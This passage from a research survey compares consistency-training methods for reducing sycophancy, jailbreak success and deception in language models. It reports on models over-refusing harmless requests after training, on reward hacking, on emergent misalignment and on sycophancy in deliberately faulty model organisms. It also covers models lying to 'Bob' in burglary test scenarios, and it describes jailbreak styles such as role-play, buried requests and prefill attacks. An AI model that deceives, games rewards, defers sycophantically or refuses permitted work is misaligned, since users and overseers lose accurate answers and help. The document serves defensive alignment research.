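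Irpan and colleagues apply the loss only to the longest run of tokens that ends both prompts, because the words of the cue have no counterpart in the clean prompt and training on all token positions made the model's behaviour diverge. If the cue comes first, as in "I like answer A, but what do you think?", the shared ending includes the whole question. If a jailbreak adds text after the request, the shared ending may be a single end marker. ACT is therefore weaker against such jailbreaks, though it still gave some protection.

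Even a loss of zero wouldn't make the model fully invariant. The model predicts the first token of its answer from the activations at the last token of the prompt, so that prediction would be the same with and without the cue. But later tokens can still depend on the cue through attention.

### How ACT compares with training on outputs

Irpan and colleagues compared ACT with BCT, which fine-tunes a model on its own clean answers, and with two other methods. The first, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes one more likely relative to the other. Here the preferred response was the model's answer to the clean prompt, and the other was its answer to the cued prompt. The second was ordinary fine-tuning on answers from an older model, GPT-3.5-Turbo.

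The first number in each cell is the percentage of questions on which the model avoided the user's wrong suggestion. The second is its accuracy on MMLU without suggestions.

| Model | Original | Older model's answers | DPO | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.8 / 52.8 | 72.0 / 60.9 | 64.0 / 58.6 | 61.7 / 61.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 70.3 / 77.3 | 71.9 / 77.2 | 82.4 / 77.7 | 80.0 / 78.7 |
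| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 64.0 / 65.3 | 66.1 / 65.3 | 73.3 / 66.5 | 74.0 / 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 73.0 / 79.7 | 72.5 / 82.9 | 80.1 / 83.3 | 79.5 / 82.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 81.4 / 66.4 | 73.0 / 89.6 | 86.7 / 87.8 | 89.2 / 89.1 |

ACT and BCT did about equally well against sycophancy. DPO was the best method for the smallest model and the worst for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Although ACT never trains on an answer, it raised accuracy slightly on three models. It lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points on the other two. On Gemma 2 2B, ACT produced only about two fifths as much improvement as patching. Training only the second half of that model's layers worked less well: the model avoided 60% of suggestions instead of 64%, so the cue's effect doesn't seem to arise only in the later layers.

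For jailbreaks, the researchers disguised harmful requests in several ways, such as asking the model to play a role or hiding the request in a long list of harmless ones. They kept only the cases where the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one, which left 830 to 1,330 training examples per model. The older answers came from the previous generation of the same model family.

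In the next table, the first number is the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over two benchmarks. The second is the percentage of harmless but alarming-looking requests that the model answered, averaged over two other benchmarks.

| Model | Original | Older model's answers | DPO | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 47 / 83 | not tested | 12 / 76 | 19 / 82 | 9 / 80 |
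| Gemma 2 27B | 58 / 84 | not tested | 8 / 81 | 19 / 85 | 10 / 81 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70 / 94 | 11 / 83 | 22 / 89 | 58 / 95 | 27 / 89 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66 / 95 | 12 / 77 | 10 / 81 | 48 / 97 | 15 / 91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58 / 94 | 13 / 85 | 6 / 74 | 38 / 88 | 6 / 76 |

BCT stopped far more attacks than ACT. On ClearHarm, one of the two attack benchmarks, BCT cut the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%, while ACT cut it only to 52.2%. But BCT also made Gemini refuse many more harmless requests. This is partly because of how the researchers chose among training runs, since some other BCT settings were slightly less safe but caused fewer needless refusals. The researchers also left out the examples of harmless requests that developers normally add to prevent such refusals.

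ACT caused few needless refusals. Its largest drop was on one test of Gemini, where the share of harmless requests answered fell from 89.5% to 81.4%, a difference of seven requests out of 86, which is within the margin of error. Irpan and colleagues speculate that ACT teaches a model to be right when it judges a request harmful, but to miss many harmful requests. ACT's refusals also read differently from BCT's. When a jailbreak told Gemini to play a boastful expert, the BCT version refused in standard language, while the ACT version stayed in character but gave no instructions.

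The two methods seem to change the network in different ways. As BCT trained Gemma 3 4B to ignore suggestions, the distance between its activations on clean and cued prompts grew. ACT reduced that distance but hardly lowered the BCT loss. A model can therefore learn to answer as if a cue were absent while its internal response to the cue grows, so matching outputs are poor evidence that the network has stopped processing the cue.

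ACT neither failed nor clearly beat BCT. Irpan and colleagues had expected one or the other, because ACT constrains the computation more directly. Applying both losses to Gemini gave about the same results as BCT alone, but the ACT loss had a very small weight, so BCT may have dominated the combined training. In a post about the work, Irpan, Turner and colleagues recommend BCT overall because it is simpler to use.

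### Why the targets come from the current model

Both ACT and BCT take their targets from the model they are training. Irpan and colleagues argue that this avoids two problems with fixed sets of example answers. The first, specification staleness, arises when a developer changes the rules the model should follow. Suppose a company wants its model to refuse requests more bluntly. Training on thousands of old, deferential refusals would now give the model the wrong tone, so someone would have to rewrite them. With consistency training, the developer changes how the model responds to plain requests and then regenerates the targets. This advantage follows from the design, but the experiments didn't test it.

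The second problem is capability staleness, where training on a weaker model's answers makes a stronger model less capable. The sycophancy results support this, since training on GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers cut Gemini's accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4%. The jailbreak results are mixed. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered more harmless requests after training on refusals from Gemini 2.0 Flash than after BCT. Its MMLU accuracy was 84.9% with the older refusals and 85.4% with its own, and the two Gemma 3 models each lost 1.6 points with older refusals. Gemini 2.0 Flash was only one generation behind, so its answers may not have been bad enough to do much harm.

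Fresh targets also carry over the current model's faults, so Irpan and colleagues filtered out cases where the model answered the plain harmful request. That filter requires a judgement about which behaviour is good. An equivalent filter for honesty would have to identify honest answers, even when nobody can check them.

### Matching attention patterns and MLP activations

Training can also impose a match outside the residual stream. Every transformer layer has attention, whose weights set how much each token draws on the others, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Gautam and colleagues introduced a consistency loss for each.

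Attention consistency training, or AttCT, compares the attention weights on the clean and cued prompts. The weights for a token sum to 1, so they form a probability distribution, and the loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions P and Q:

½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½(P + Q).

Suppose a token puts 70% of its attention on the question and 30% on option B, and a cue swaps the two percentages. The divergence between the two attention distributions is then 0.08. It is zero when the distributions are identical and at most ln 2, about 0.69.

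MLP consistency training (MLPCT) compares the values inside each MLP across two prompts by measuring the angle between the two vectors. The MLP's weights stay frozen, so training has to change the information that attention passes to it.

The internal methods reduced the effect of suggested answers much more than BCT did. Gautam and colleagues measured how much more often a model chose the suggested option with the cue than without it. On held-out questions, AttCT removed 98% of this effect, ACT 96%, MLPCT 81% and BCT 22%, averaged over five models with 4 to 27 billion weights.

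BCT's poor result conflicts with the earlier comparison, in which it matched ACT on one of the same models, Gemma 3 4B. The two teams trained BCT differently, and its success may depend heavily on the training setup.

The networks' success was also mostly limited to suggested answers, the kind of cue they trained on. On a separate set of questions, in which users describe themselves and their views, the original models gave the sycophantic answer 90% of the time, where 50% would mean no sycophancy. After training, the averages for the four methods were still between 78% and 84%.

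AttCT's effect on jailbreaks varied by model. It roughly halved the success rate of ClearHarm attacks on both Gemma 3 models but raised it from 6% to 27% on Qwen3-4B.

Gautam and colleagues also tried the internal methods on the newer threats for which BCT had worked well:

- **Adopted personas.** After reading 32 biographical facts about a villain, the original model claimed to be that person 93% of the time. AttCT reduced this to 49% and ACT to 39%. MLPCT reduced it to zero, but it also lowered the model's alignment score from 90 to 60 when the facts described harmless people such as Marie Curie.
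- **Prefill attacks.** The attacker's words come after the prompt, and a token can't draw on later ones. The prompt's activations are therefore identical with and without the attack, so the internal losses have nothing to correct. On Gemma 3 27B, ACT made matters worse, raising the attack's effect from 36 to 80 percentage points.
- **Distress after repeated rejection.** On everyday requests, 62% of the original model's replies showed high distress by the twentieth turn. The three internal methods raised this to between 85% and 90%. Ordinary instruction training also raised it, to 78%, so the internal losses may not explain the whole increase.

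The last failure may have occurred because the clean prompt contains only the user's request, so most of the long conversation in the cued prompt has no counterpart to match. BCT avoids this problem because it needs only a calm reply as its target.

The researchers tested only BCT against a fourth threat. Developers can limit the damage from harmful training data by adding a system prompt that describes the bad behaviour, so that the model associates the behaviour with the prompt. Restoring the prompt later brings the behaviour back, and in one experiment it made 29% to 40% of responses misaligned, depending on the model. The researchers treated the prompt as a cue and used BCT to train the model to answer as it would without the prompt. This brought the rate close to zero, and paraphrases of the prompt also lost most of their effect.

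Gautam, Shah and colleagues conclude from these results that, as a practical rule, internal matching suits failures caused by a removable piece of text, where each remaining token has a clean counterpart, while output matching suits those that develop over a whole response or conversation.

They also found that ACT, AttCT and MLPCT shifted the activations in nearly the same direction, even though each loss targets a different part of the network. BCT's shift was unrelated to theirs in the middle layers and partly opposed to it in later ones. On some questions, the original model followed the user to a wrong answer while the trained models answered correctly. Copying the residual stream from one layer of an ACT-trained model into the original model corrected 78% of these wrong answers. The correction therefore seems fairly concentrated, which could make it easier to inspect than a change spread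 across the network.

### Self-other overlap

ACT trains a network to treat two versions of a request alike. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) instead describes training a network to represent itself and other people alike. The idea comes from neuroscience. Unusually altruistic people show more overlap between their neural responses to their own distress and to other people's, while people with psychopathic traits show less overlap in response to pain.

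An earlier post, AE Studio's *Self-Other Overlap*, describes this overlap as a prior relevant to alignment. *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* compares a related property to translation invariance. A network that has learned the concept of an action can represent it the same way regardless of who performs it.

The method uses pairs of unfinished prompts. In one, the model wants to steal an object and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, a man called Bob wants to steal it and the model has to suggest a room to Bob. The loss is the mean squared difference

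(1/n) ‖A_self − A_other‖²,

where A_self and A_other each contain n activations from the attention part of one layer. The reasoning is that a model has no motive to mislead itself, so if it processes advice to Bob like advice to itself, it should give Bob honest advice too.

Unlike ACT's loss, this one has no frozen target. Training can reduce it by making the model represent Bob more like itself, or itself more like Bob. The loss doesn't favour the honest direction, so the results depend on which way training moves the network.

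In the main test, the prompt places the model in a house with Bob, a burglar. One room contains a cheap object and another an expensive one. The prompt tells the model that it wants to steal the expensive object and keep it from others, and Bob asks where that object is. Carauleanu and colleagues count naming the wrong room as deception. They trained each model five times with different random seeds and tested each version on 250 examples.

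| Measure | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 27B | CalmeRys 78B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers, original | 73.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Deceptive answers, told to be honest | 73.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Deceptive answers, after overlap training | 17.3% | 9.4% | 2.7% |
| Deceptive answers in a treasure hunt, after training | 99.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Deceptive answers in an escape room, after training | 59.2% | 6.6% | 0.5% |
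| General ability out of 10, before and after | 7.26, 7.3 | 8.81, 8.40 | 8.96, 8.5 |

The effect is large, and for the two bigger models it carried over to the treasure hunt and the escape room, where the original models nearly always deceived Bob. It also held under changes to Bob's name, the wording of his question and the description of the goal.

However, the tests don't show that the models became honest. Every scenario involves someone who wants the valuable object or the key, so the honest answer is always the room that contains it. A model that had only learned to name that room would get a perfect score. A useful control would have Bob look for the plastic fork instead.

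In one published response from after training, for example, Mistral correctly directed Bob to the dining room, where there was an espresso machine, but added, "The plastic fork in the bedroom is a decoy to mislead others." Nothing in the scenario suggests that the fork is a decoy, but the test still counts the response as honest because it names the right room.

The scenario is also an odd test of honesty, because the prompt gives the model a thief's goal and a choice between two rooms. An honest person could refuse to help a burglar without lying to him, but the prompt allowed the two larger models to answer only with the name of a room. The original models may have been playing the role the prompt gave them, which would not be lying under Anthropic's standard.

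Carauleanu and colleagues also tested the method on a simple game in which a red agent follows a blue agent that knows which of two landmarks is the goal. They first rewarded the blue agent for luring the red one to the wrong landmark. Overlap training then made the blue agent's behaviour much closer to that of an agent with no incentive to deceive, even though the reward for deception remained. They added a second loss that kept the blue agent's movements close to the original policy's, to preserve its ability to play.

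In this game, the "self" activations come from moments when the red agent is out of sight, and the "other" activations come from the same moments with the red agent placed in view. Matching the two sets makes the blue agent respond less to the red one. This prevents deception, because the blue agent can't lure the red agent into following it while ignoring it, but it would also make the blue agent worse at helping the red one.

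No independent team appears to have replicated these results. The rate of deception before training also seems sensitive to the setup. An earlier version of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* reported that Mistral deceived Bob in 95.2% of cases, and the later version reported 73.6%. Carauleanu and colleagues say their scenarios are simple and propose testing the method on models trained to hide their intentions.

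### Whether an honest agent should have this invariance

Unlike shifting an image, replacing "you" with "Bob" in a prompt often changes the right answer. If a user asks for a sandwich, an assistant should make one for the user, not for itself. Ordinary training rewards a model for keeping such distinctions, so it may undo the overlap in activations over time.

The swap's effect on honesty depends on which part of the prompt it changes. The espresso machine's location doesn't depend on who wants to know, so an honest model that answers at all should give Bob the same location as anyone else. But "Where do you think it is?" and "Where does Bob think it is?" have different answers whenever Bob is mistaken.

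Too much overlap could make a model less honest. Suppose the model is 90% sure that the machine is in the dining room and thinks Bob would put the chance at 20%. An honest model reports 90% as its own belief and 20% as Bob's. If overlap training pulled both estimates to 55%, the model would misstate both what it originally believed and what it thought Bob believed. Sycophancy and the human simulator involve a similar confusion, because in both, another person's opinion replaces the model's own.

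Studies of people suggest that this drawback is real. Medical Xpress (2020) describes an experiment in which people's neural patterns for themselves and a partner could become more or less distinct. When the patterns overlapped more, people got worse at telling their own thoughts from their partner's.

Carauleanu and colleagues checked for this problem with a scenario in which the model and Bob each find the same kind of object in a different room. After training, Mistral and Gemma still answered correctly every time when asked where Bob thinks the object is, and CalmeRys did so 95.2% of the time. This shows that the training didn't completely erase the models' distinction between themselves and Bob. But the prompt states which room Bob explored, and his belief about what he saw there is true. A harder test would give Bob a false belief, then ask the model both what he believes and what is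 true.

A narrower invariance would avoid much of the difficulty. A developer could change only the person asking, keep the model's goals and everyone's beliefs fixed, and train the model to give everyone the same location. This would stop the model from lying to Bob while telling a friend the truth, but it would still allow the model to give everyone the same false location.

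## What consistency training does and does not teach

Nearly all the sycophancy tests described so far give the model a wrong suggestion and count how often it resists. A model can score well either by judging each suggestion on its merits or by ignoring all suggestions. Tests must also include correct suggestions to show which behavior consistency training produces.

### Four methods on the same data

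Gupta and colleagues did this for four methods. BCT trains on the model's own clean answers, ACT matches its residual-stream activations, AttCT matches its attention patterns, and RMCT uses rewards to make it choose an answer equally often whether or not the prompt suggests it. Each method came from a different paper with its own data and models, so the earlier results were hard to compare.

The researchers trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with each method on the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions, using three random seeds. Every training prompt began with a suggested answer, such as "I believe the best solution is B, any disagreements?" The suggestion was right for 239 questions. Before each experiment, the researchers wrote down their predictions and how they would score them. Of 27 scored predictions, 14 held, and several of the others failed narrowly or because of a single method.

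The two main measures are harmful-cue following and helpful-cue following. The first is how often a wrong suggestion makes the model choose the suggested option, among questions it answers correctly without a cue. The second is how often a correct suggestion leads the model to the right answer, among questions it gets wrong without a cue. The table gives harmful-cue following on new questions.

| Model and cue | Original | BCT | ACT | AttCT | RMCT |
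|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, trained cue | 49.0% | 11.6% | 24.1% | 25.7% | 9.1% |
| Gemma, average of five untrained cues | 54.6% | 42.1% | 47.9% | 48.6% | 28.2% |
| Llama, trained cue | 55.5% | 35.0% | 23.6% | 27.4% | 4.2% |
| Llama, average of five untrained cues | 42.1% | 42.1% | 32.6% | 34.8% | 18.8% |

All four methods reduced the influence of the trained cue, and most somewhat reduced that of the untrained ones. BCT had no average effect on untrained cues in Llama because it made one of them, an argument in the prompt for a wrong answer, much more influential. Llama followed this harmful cue 74% of the time after BCT, up from 51%. Gemma also followed it more often, rising from 74% to 82%, whereas the original BCT experiments on GPT-3.5 had found a small fall.

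### Correct suggestions lose their influence too

Gupta and colleagues tested whether the models had learned to judge suggestions, using questions that a model answered wrongly both before and after training. They suggested the correct answer in one prompt and a different wrong answer in another, always before the answer options. The table shows how often the model gave the suggested answer before and after training.

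| Model and method | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 62% → 6% | 57% → 5% |
| Gemma, ACT | 66% → 9% | 58% → 4% |
| Gemma, AttCT | 66% → 12% | 59% → 8% |
| Gemma, RMCT | 61% → 11% | 56% → 4% |
| Llama, BCT | 63% → 24% | 57% → 17% |
| Llama, ACT | 66% → 18% | 57% → 15% |
| Llama, AttCT | 66% → 21% | 56% → 17% |
| Llama, RMCT | 58% → 5% | 56% → 5% |

Correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones. Gemma after RMCT may be an exception, because the little influence that remained favoured correct suggestions more than before, at least in log-odds.

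The researchers also compared how much helpful-cue and harmful-cue following fell across all cue positions. They call a method selective if it lowers harmful-cue following by at least 5 percentage points and helpful-cue following by no more than half as much. No method came close to meeting this standard. Helpful-cue following fell by 1.10 to 1.36 times as much as harmful-cue following in seven of the eight cases, and by 3.55 times as much for BCT on Llama, where harmful-cue following hardly fell.

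We should expect this from the training objectives. All four compare the model's behaviour on the cued and clean prompts, so a model can satisfy them by ignoring the cue, whether or not the suggestion is right. Some of the BCT examples taught the models to reject correct answers. Of the 239 questions with a correct suggestion, Gemma's recorded answer disagreed with the suggestion on 144 and Llama's on 114.

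Whether ignoring a suggestion is a mistake depends on how reliable the user is. In the earlier savings example, the model without a cue gives C a probability of 5% and D 95%. Suppose there are four options, and the user picks the right one 80% of the time and otherwise picks a wrong one at random. If the user suggests C, Bayes' rule gives C a probability of

0.05 × 0.8 / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.067) = 0.39.

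If the user is right only 25% of the time, the same as guessing, the probability of C stays at 5%. Ignoring the suggestion is therefore right only when the user does no better than chance. In the training data, the suggestion was right about 20% of the time, so even a model trained purely for accuracy would have had little reason to follow it. Ignoring suggestions becomes a problem when users know more than the ones in the training data.

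The original models also had little skill at judging suggestions. On the questions in the table above, they accepted 58% to 66% of correct suggestions and 56% to 59% of wrong ones. A selective method would have had to improve the models' judgement, which is hard to do with training that never uses the right answers.

Gupta and colleagues tried two versions of BCT that try to put right answers back into the training targets, which might make the training more selective. Bayes-BCT shifts the target towards the suggestion as if the user were right with a fixed probability, as in the calculation above. The other version uses the answer key. It keeps the model's own answer where that is right, replaces a wrong answer with the suggestion where the suggestion is right, and drops the remaining examples. Both versions preserved more helpful-cue following than ordinary BCT but removed less harmful-cue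 following. With the answer key, the two rates fell by 24 and 23 percentage points in Gemma, compared with 38 and 30 for ordinary BCT.

A trained model that wrongly believes the answer is D, and gives D despite a correct suggestion, is still honest because it is reporting its belief. But it has lost a way to correct that belief, so training meant to make a model's answers more honest can make them less accurate.

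### Resisting bad advice and accepting good advice

Other ways of reducing sycophancy have a similar drawback. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) measured how often models adopt a user's wrong answer and how often they adopt a right one, by default and with simple remedies such as a system prompt warning against sycophancy. The two rates rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.90 among open-weight models. A remedy can therefore score well on a sycophancy test by making a model less likely to adopt any answer a user gives, right or wrong.

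*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) compared how models react to unsupported pushback and to genuine evidence, and found that the two reactions seem to rely on overlapping neurons and attention heads. Adjusting the activations to separate the two reactions gave modest gains on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. How far they could be separated varied between models and tasks.

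It seems possible to train a model to resist persuasion and to accept it at the same time, using correct answers as a guide. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had two language models debate trivia questions and generated several possible replies at each turn. They scored each reply by whether it gave the right answer and by how many right answers followed from it. They then used pairs of better and worse replies to train one version of each model only to resist persuasion, another only to accept it, and a third on an equal mix of the two.

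The original Llama-3.1-70B adopted misinformation in 61% of cases, compared with 15% for a version trained only to resist it and 23% for the balanced version. When a user replied "I don't think so. Are you sure?", the original model's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 73% to 40%, while the balanced version stayed at 73%. The resist-only version also held its answers, but its accuracy started at only 44%, averaged over three runs that differed widely. On a test where half the challenges were right and half were wrong, resist-only training made models reject too many challenges. Balanced training raised average accuracy across three models from 48.9% to 63.9%.

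Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also found that the balanced models tended to switch answers when they gave the proposed answer a high probability and their current answer a low one. How confident the other speaker sounded had less influence. This is close to what one would want from an honest model that can learn from others. But it isn't an invariance, since the model's response still depends on which answer is proposed. The training also needs questions with known answers. Gupta and colleagues cite a similar result by Wang and colleagues, who made half of the suggestions correct and rewarded correct answers whether the suggestion was right or wrong. Their models maintained their performance when the suggestion was right.

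Training a model to ignore a cue can also make it ignore useful parts of its prompt. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) studied two reasoning models with 32 billion weights, QwQ-32B and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. They collected cases in which a model gave a true answer in a neutral setting but a false one under pressure, for instance when its system prompt gave it the goal of agreeing with the user. They then trained the model to give its neutral response under pressure, which is essentially bias-augmented consistency training (BCT).

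The training removed almost all of the deception, but the models became worse at following harmless system prompt instructions and at keeping secrets the prompt asked them to keep. They also stopped mentioning the pressure in their reasoning, much as Imran and colleagues had found for cues. Tang and Khanna call this context blindness. A test that measures only deception and general ability would miss it. According to Gupta and colleagues, the same models also became less likely to agree with a user who suggested the correct answer.

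The proposed remedy, PACT, keeps the model's neutral answer and reasoning in the target response but adds a short opening in which the model notes the pressure and decides to answer on the merits. It also mixes in examples of the original model following ordinary system prompts. PACT cut deception on new questions from 50–67% to 1.0–2.5%, and the models still followed instructions and kept secrets about as well as before.

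The added opening comes from a few set phrases, so a mention of pressure in the reasoning may show only that the model has learned to write these phrases. Ten further training steps on deceptive examples could also restore most of the deception. Tang and Khanna could make the training withstand this particular attack by simulating it in advance, but the model then used its context less.

### Moving the cue

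Gupta and colleagues tested whether a model trained to ignore a suggestion would ignore it anywhere in the prompt, as a convolution detects a pattern anywhere in an image. They placed the same suggestions before the question (as in training), just before the answer options, just after them, or at the end of the prompt. The table shows the share of harmful-cue following that each method removed, so a negative number means that training increased it.

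| Model and method | Before the question | Before the options | After the options | End of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 95.1% | 88.5% | 40.3% | 18.0% |
| Gemma, ACT | 92.0% | 79.1% | 12.7% | 9.3% |
| Gemma, AttCT | 91.2% | 78.4% | 6.4% | 2.5% |
| Gemma, RMCT | 92.4% | 91.8% | 54.2% | 38.2% |
| Llama, BCT | 72.0% | 45.5% | −15.2% | −20.7% |
| Llama, ACT | 92.5% | 69.8% | 9.5% | 7.1% |
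| Llama, AttCT | 92.0% | 66.5% | 7.4% | 5.4% |
| Llama, RMCT | 97.3% | 92.3% | 74.7% | 61.5% |

Moving a single sentence undid most of the benefit of ACT and AttCT. New wordings mattered much less. When a suggestion came before the options, the methods reduced its influence about as much whether or not its wording had appeared in training.

RMCT on Llama is an exception. RMCT on Gemma appears to be another mostly because of the trained model's tendency to answer D, described earlier. In a stricter count that accounts for this tendency, RMCT removed 18% of harmful-cue following when the cue came just after the options and 10% when it came at the end, compared with 36% and 14% for BCT.

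Suggestions placed after the options had a stronger effect on the original model, which could have explained the pattern. But in a comparison limited to combinations of wording and position that had similar effects on that model, ACT on Llama still removed 82% of harmful-cue following when the suggestion came before the options and 17% when it came after.

Part of the reason may be that each token in a transformer can draw only on earlier tokens. A suggestion at the start can therefore affect how the network processes the whole question, and training can change that processing. A suggestion at the end can affect the answer only through the few tokens that follow it. The experiments don't test this explanation directly.

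Training with cues at varied positions helps when the cue comes at the end of the prompt. Gupta and colleagues placed BCT's training cues at all four positions, as the original BCT recipe does, and this removed 93% of harmful-cue following at the end of the prompt in Gemma and 55% in Llama. But in Llama, the reduction for cues before the question fell from 72% to 38%. Helpful-cue following also fell more than with ordinary BCT in both models, so the models had learned to ignore cues in more places without getting better at judging them.

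### The heads that carry the cue

An order-invariant architecture keeps information about order from reaching the answer. Consistency training could in principle do the same for a cue by removing whatever carries it through the network. Gupta, Zhang and Jin earlier identified a small circuit of attention heads that carries the cue in ordinary models. Reader heads draw on the cue, and writer heads carry much of its effect on the answer. The new experiments tracked seven of these heads in Gemma and three in Llama.

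The researchers took questions on which a cue still misled a trained model and replaced these heads' activations with those from the clean prompt. This corrected between 60% and 91% of the errors, depending on the model and method. In the untrained models, it corrected 82% of errors for Gemma and 65% for Llama, while replacing the activations of random heads in the same layers corrected at most about 12%. Most of the trained models' errors came from cues they had not been trained on, but the circuit also accounted for most of their remaining errors on the trained cue.

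To find where the improvement came from, they copied the trained model's attention weights into the original model, one block of layers at a time. For ACT and AttCT, copying either of the two blocks before the circuit reproduced 49% to 73% of the improvement, while copying the layers after it reproduced at most 8%. BCT gave a similar result on Gemma, but on Llama the later layers accounted for a quarter of its effect. RMCT also changes other kinds of weights, so they could not locate its effect with this test.

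The training seems mostly to reduce the cue's influence on the answer while leaving the circuit in place. On Gemma questions that ACT or AttCT had corrected, the reader heads' attention to the trained cue fell by about a fifth. Where the cue still influenced the answer, their attention hardly changed. This is only a correlation, and the overall fall in attention was smaller than the researchers had predicted.

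This does not necessarily contradict the evidence in the previous section that BCT and ACT shift a network's activations differently. Those measurements did not include this circuit, so the two methods may still leave the same heads in use.

If the circuit survives, later training might strengthen it again. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned every model for 125 steps on harmless instructions, and all became more sycophantic. Harmful-cue following rose from 4% to 19% in the Llama model trained with RMCT. It also rose in the original models, from 56% to 70% in Llama, so much of the increase was probably a general effect of the fine-tuning.

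These findings come from two small models that answered with a single letter. BCT and RMCT were designed for models that reason before answering, and a model that reasons has more chance to judge a suggestion. The researchers also tried RMCT in its original setting, where the published training had cut switching to a wrong answer from 65% to about 14%. Their runs cut it only to about 36%, possibly because they ran the training and the test differently. The results for position and the circuit might look different in larger models, but the lack of selectivity follows from the objectives, so it would be surprising if it disappeared in larger models.

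### Training on faulty answers

Consistency training uses the model's own behaviour as its target, so it can also reinforce bad behaviour. Africa and Mani tested this on models with deliberately induced faults. They used seven open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion weights and four faults:

- **Reward hacking:** exploiting flaws in how a task is scored.
- **Emergent misalignment:** induced here by training on risky financial advice.
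- **Spurious correlation:** treating a mention of "ambiance" in a restaurant review as a sign that the review is positive.
- **Sycophancy:** confirming a user's wrong answer to a problem about greatest common divisors.

With five random seeds for each of the five smaller models and one for each 70B model, this made 108 model organisms. The researchers then applied seven consistency methods and measured each fault again. They report 602 runs, but their statistical tests cover 682, apparently because they counted the 160 runs with ACT and BCT as 80 in the smaller total.

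Five of the methods generate answers and fine-tune the model on them. Self-confidence samples three answers and keeps the one the model considers most probable. Diverse decoding generates answers in three ways and has another model choose. Multi-view consistency keeps an answer only if the model agrees with it when asked in another format. Self-refinement has the model improve a draft, and self-rewarding has it score its own answer. The other two are ACT and BCT.

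Some methods sample several answers and train on the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani prove that if the probability of an answer showing the fault never falls as its score rises, this selection leaves the fault at least as common as before, and sampling more answers can't make it less common. If the probability never rises with the score, selection has the opposite effect.

Suppose half of a model's answers score low and half score high, and 20% of the low-scoring answers and 60% of the high-scoring ones are sycophantic. A random answer is then sycophantic 40% of the time. If the method picks the better of two answers, it picks a low-scoring one only when both score low, which happens a quarter of the time. The sycophancy rate becomes 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 60% = 50%. If it picks the best of four, the rate is 57.5%.

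In the experiments, selection explained little. The share of faulty answers usually varied by less than 10 percentage points across scores. The effect also didn't grow steadily with the number of answers to choose from. Self-rewarding reduced reward hacking most when the model generated only one answer, which left nothing to select, and had no effect when there were eight.

Yet the training often changed the faults considerably. The table shows the results for ACT and BCT, with the average change in percentage points.

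| Fault | Average rate before | Runs in which ACT reduced it | Change with ACT | Runs in which BCT reduced it | Change with BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76% | 20 of 20 | −55.2 | 19 of 20 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 18% | 19 of 20 | −17.2 | 19 of 20 | −17.5 |
| Spurious correlation | 40% | 6 of 20 | +9.5 | 14 of 20 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 78% | 2 of 20 | +18.8 | 7 of 20 | +10.0 |

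The increase in sycophancy is statistically significant for ACT but not for BCT. Across all seven methods, only 43 of 174 runs reduced sycophancy.

The large reductions in the other faults may partly reflect damage to the models. On the MMLU exam questions, where guessing scores 25%, models averaged 28% after ACT and 26% after BCT, compared with about 52% after the other five methods. A model that can no longer answer exam questions may also be unable to exploit a flawed test. The scores for each base model in the paper's appendix conflict with these averages, so it is hard to know how serious the damage was.

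The other methods had smaller effects. Diverse decoding and self-refinement each reduced reward hacking in 20 of 25 runs (80%) on models with up to 20 billion weights. Each made it worse in both of its runs on 70B models, which lowers the overall rate to 20 of 27, or 74%. The paper gives both percentages in different places.

As a control, Africa and Mani fine-tuned models on their single most likely answer to each prompt, without scoring or filtering the answers. This reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, which suggests that much of the benefit came from training on the model's own text. Similarly, in Gupta and colleagues' chatbot experiments on Gemma, training on clean answers alone produced about two thirds of BCT's effect on the trained cue.

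Sycophancy fell by 0.7 percentage points on average in the control, while four of the five answer-generating methods raised it by 4 to 8 points. Africa and Mani take this as evidence that the increase comes from scoring and selection. The evidence is fairly weak, however. The control reduced sycophancy in only 30% of its runs, which is within the range for the other methods, and only multi-view consistency differed significantly from it in a direct comparison. ACT also had the largest increase, even though it involves no selection.

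### Why sycophancy rose here and fell elsewhere

The rise in sycophancy contrasts with the earlier results, in which ACT and BCT reliably reduced it. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to how the models behaved before training. Irpan and colleagues started with ordinary chatbots, whose answers to clean prompts are mostly not sycophantic, so copying those answers to cued prompts made the models less sycophantic. The model organisms were already sycophantic, and so were many of the answers they generated as training targets.

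This fits the methods that generate answers better than it fits BCT and ACT. In the paper's example of a clean prompt for BCT and ACT, the user asks only for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, so there is no opinion for the model to agree with. Something else, such as the general damage to the models, may have contributed. The version of BCT in the appendix also differs from the original in that it matches the model's next-token probabilities instead of fine-tuning on a recorded response.

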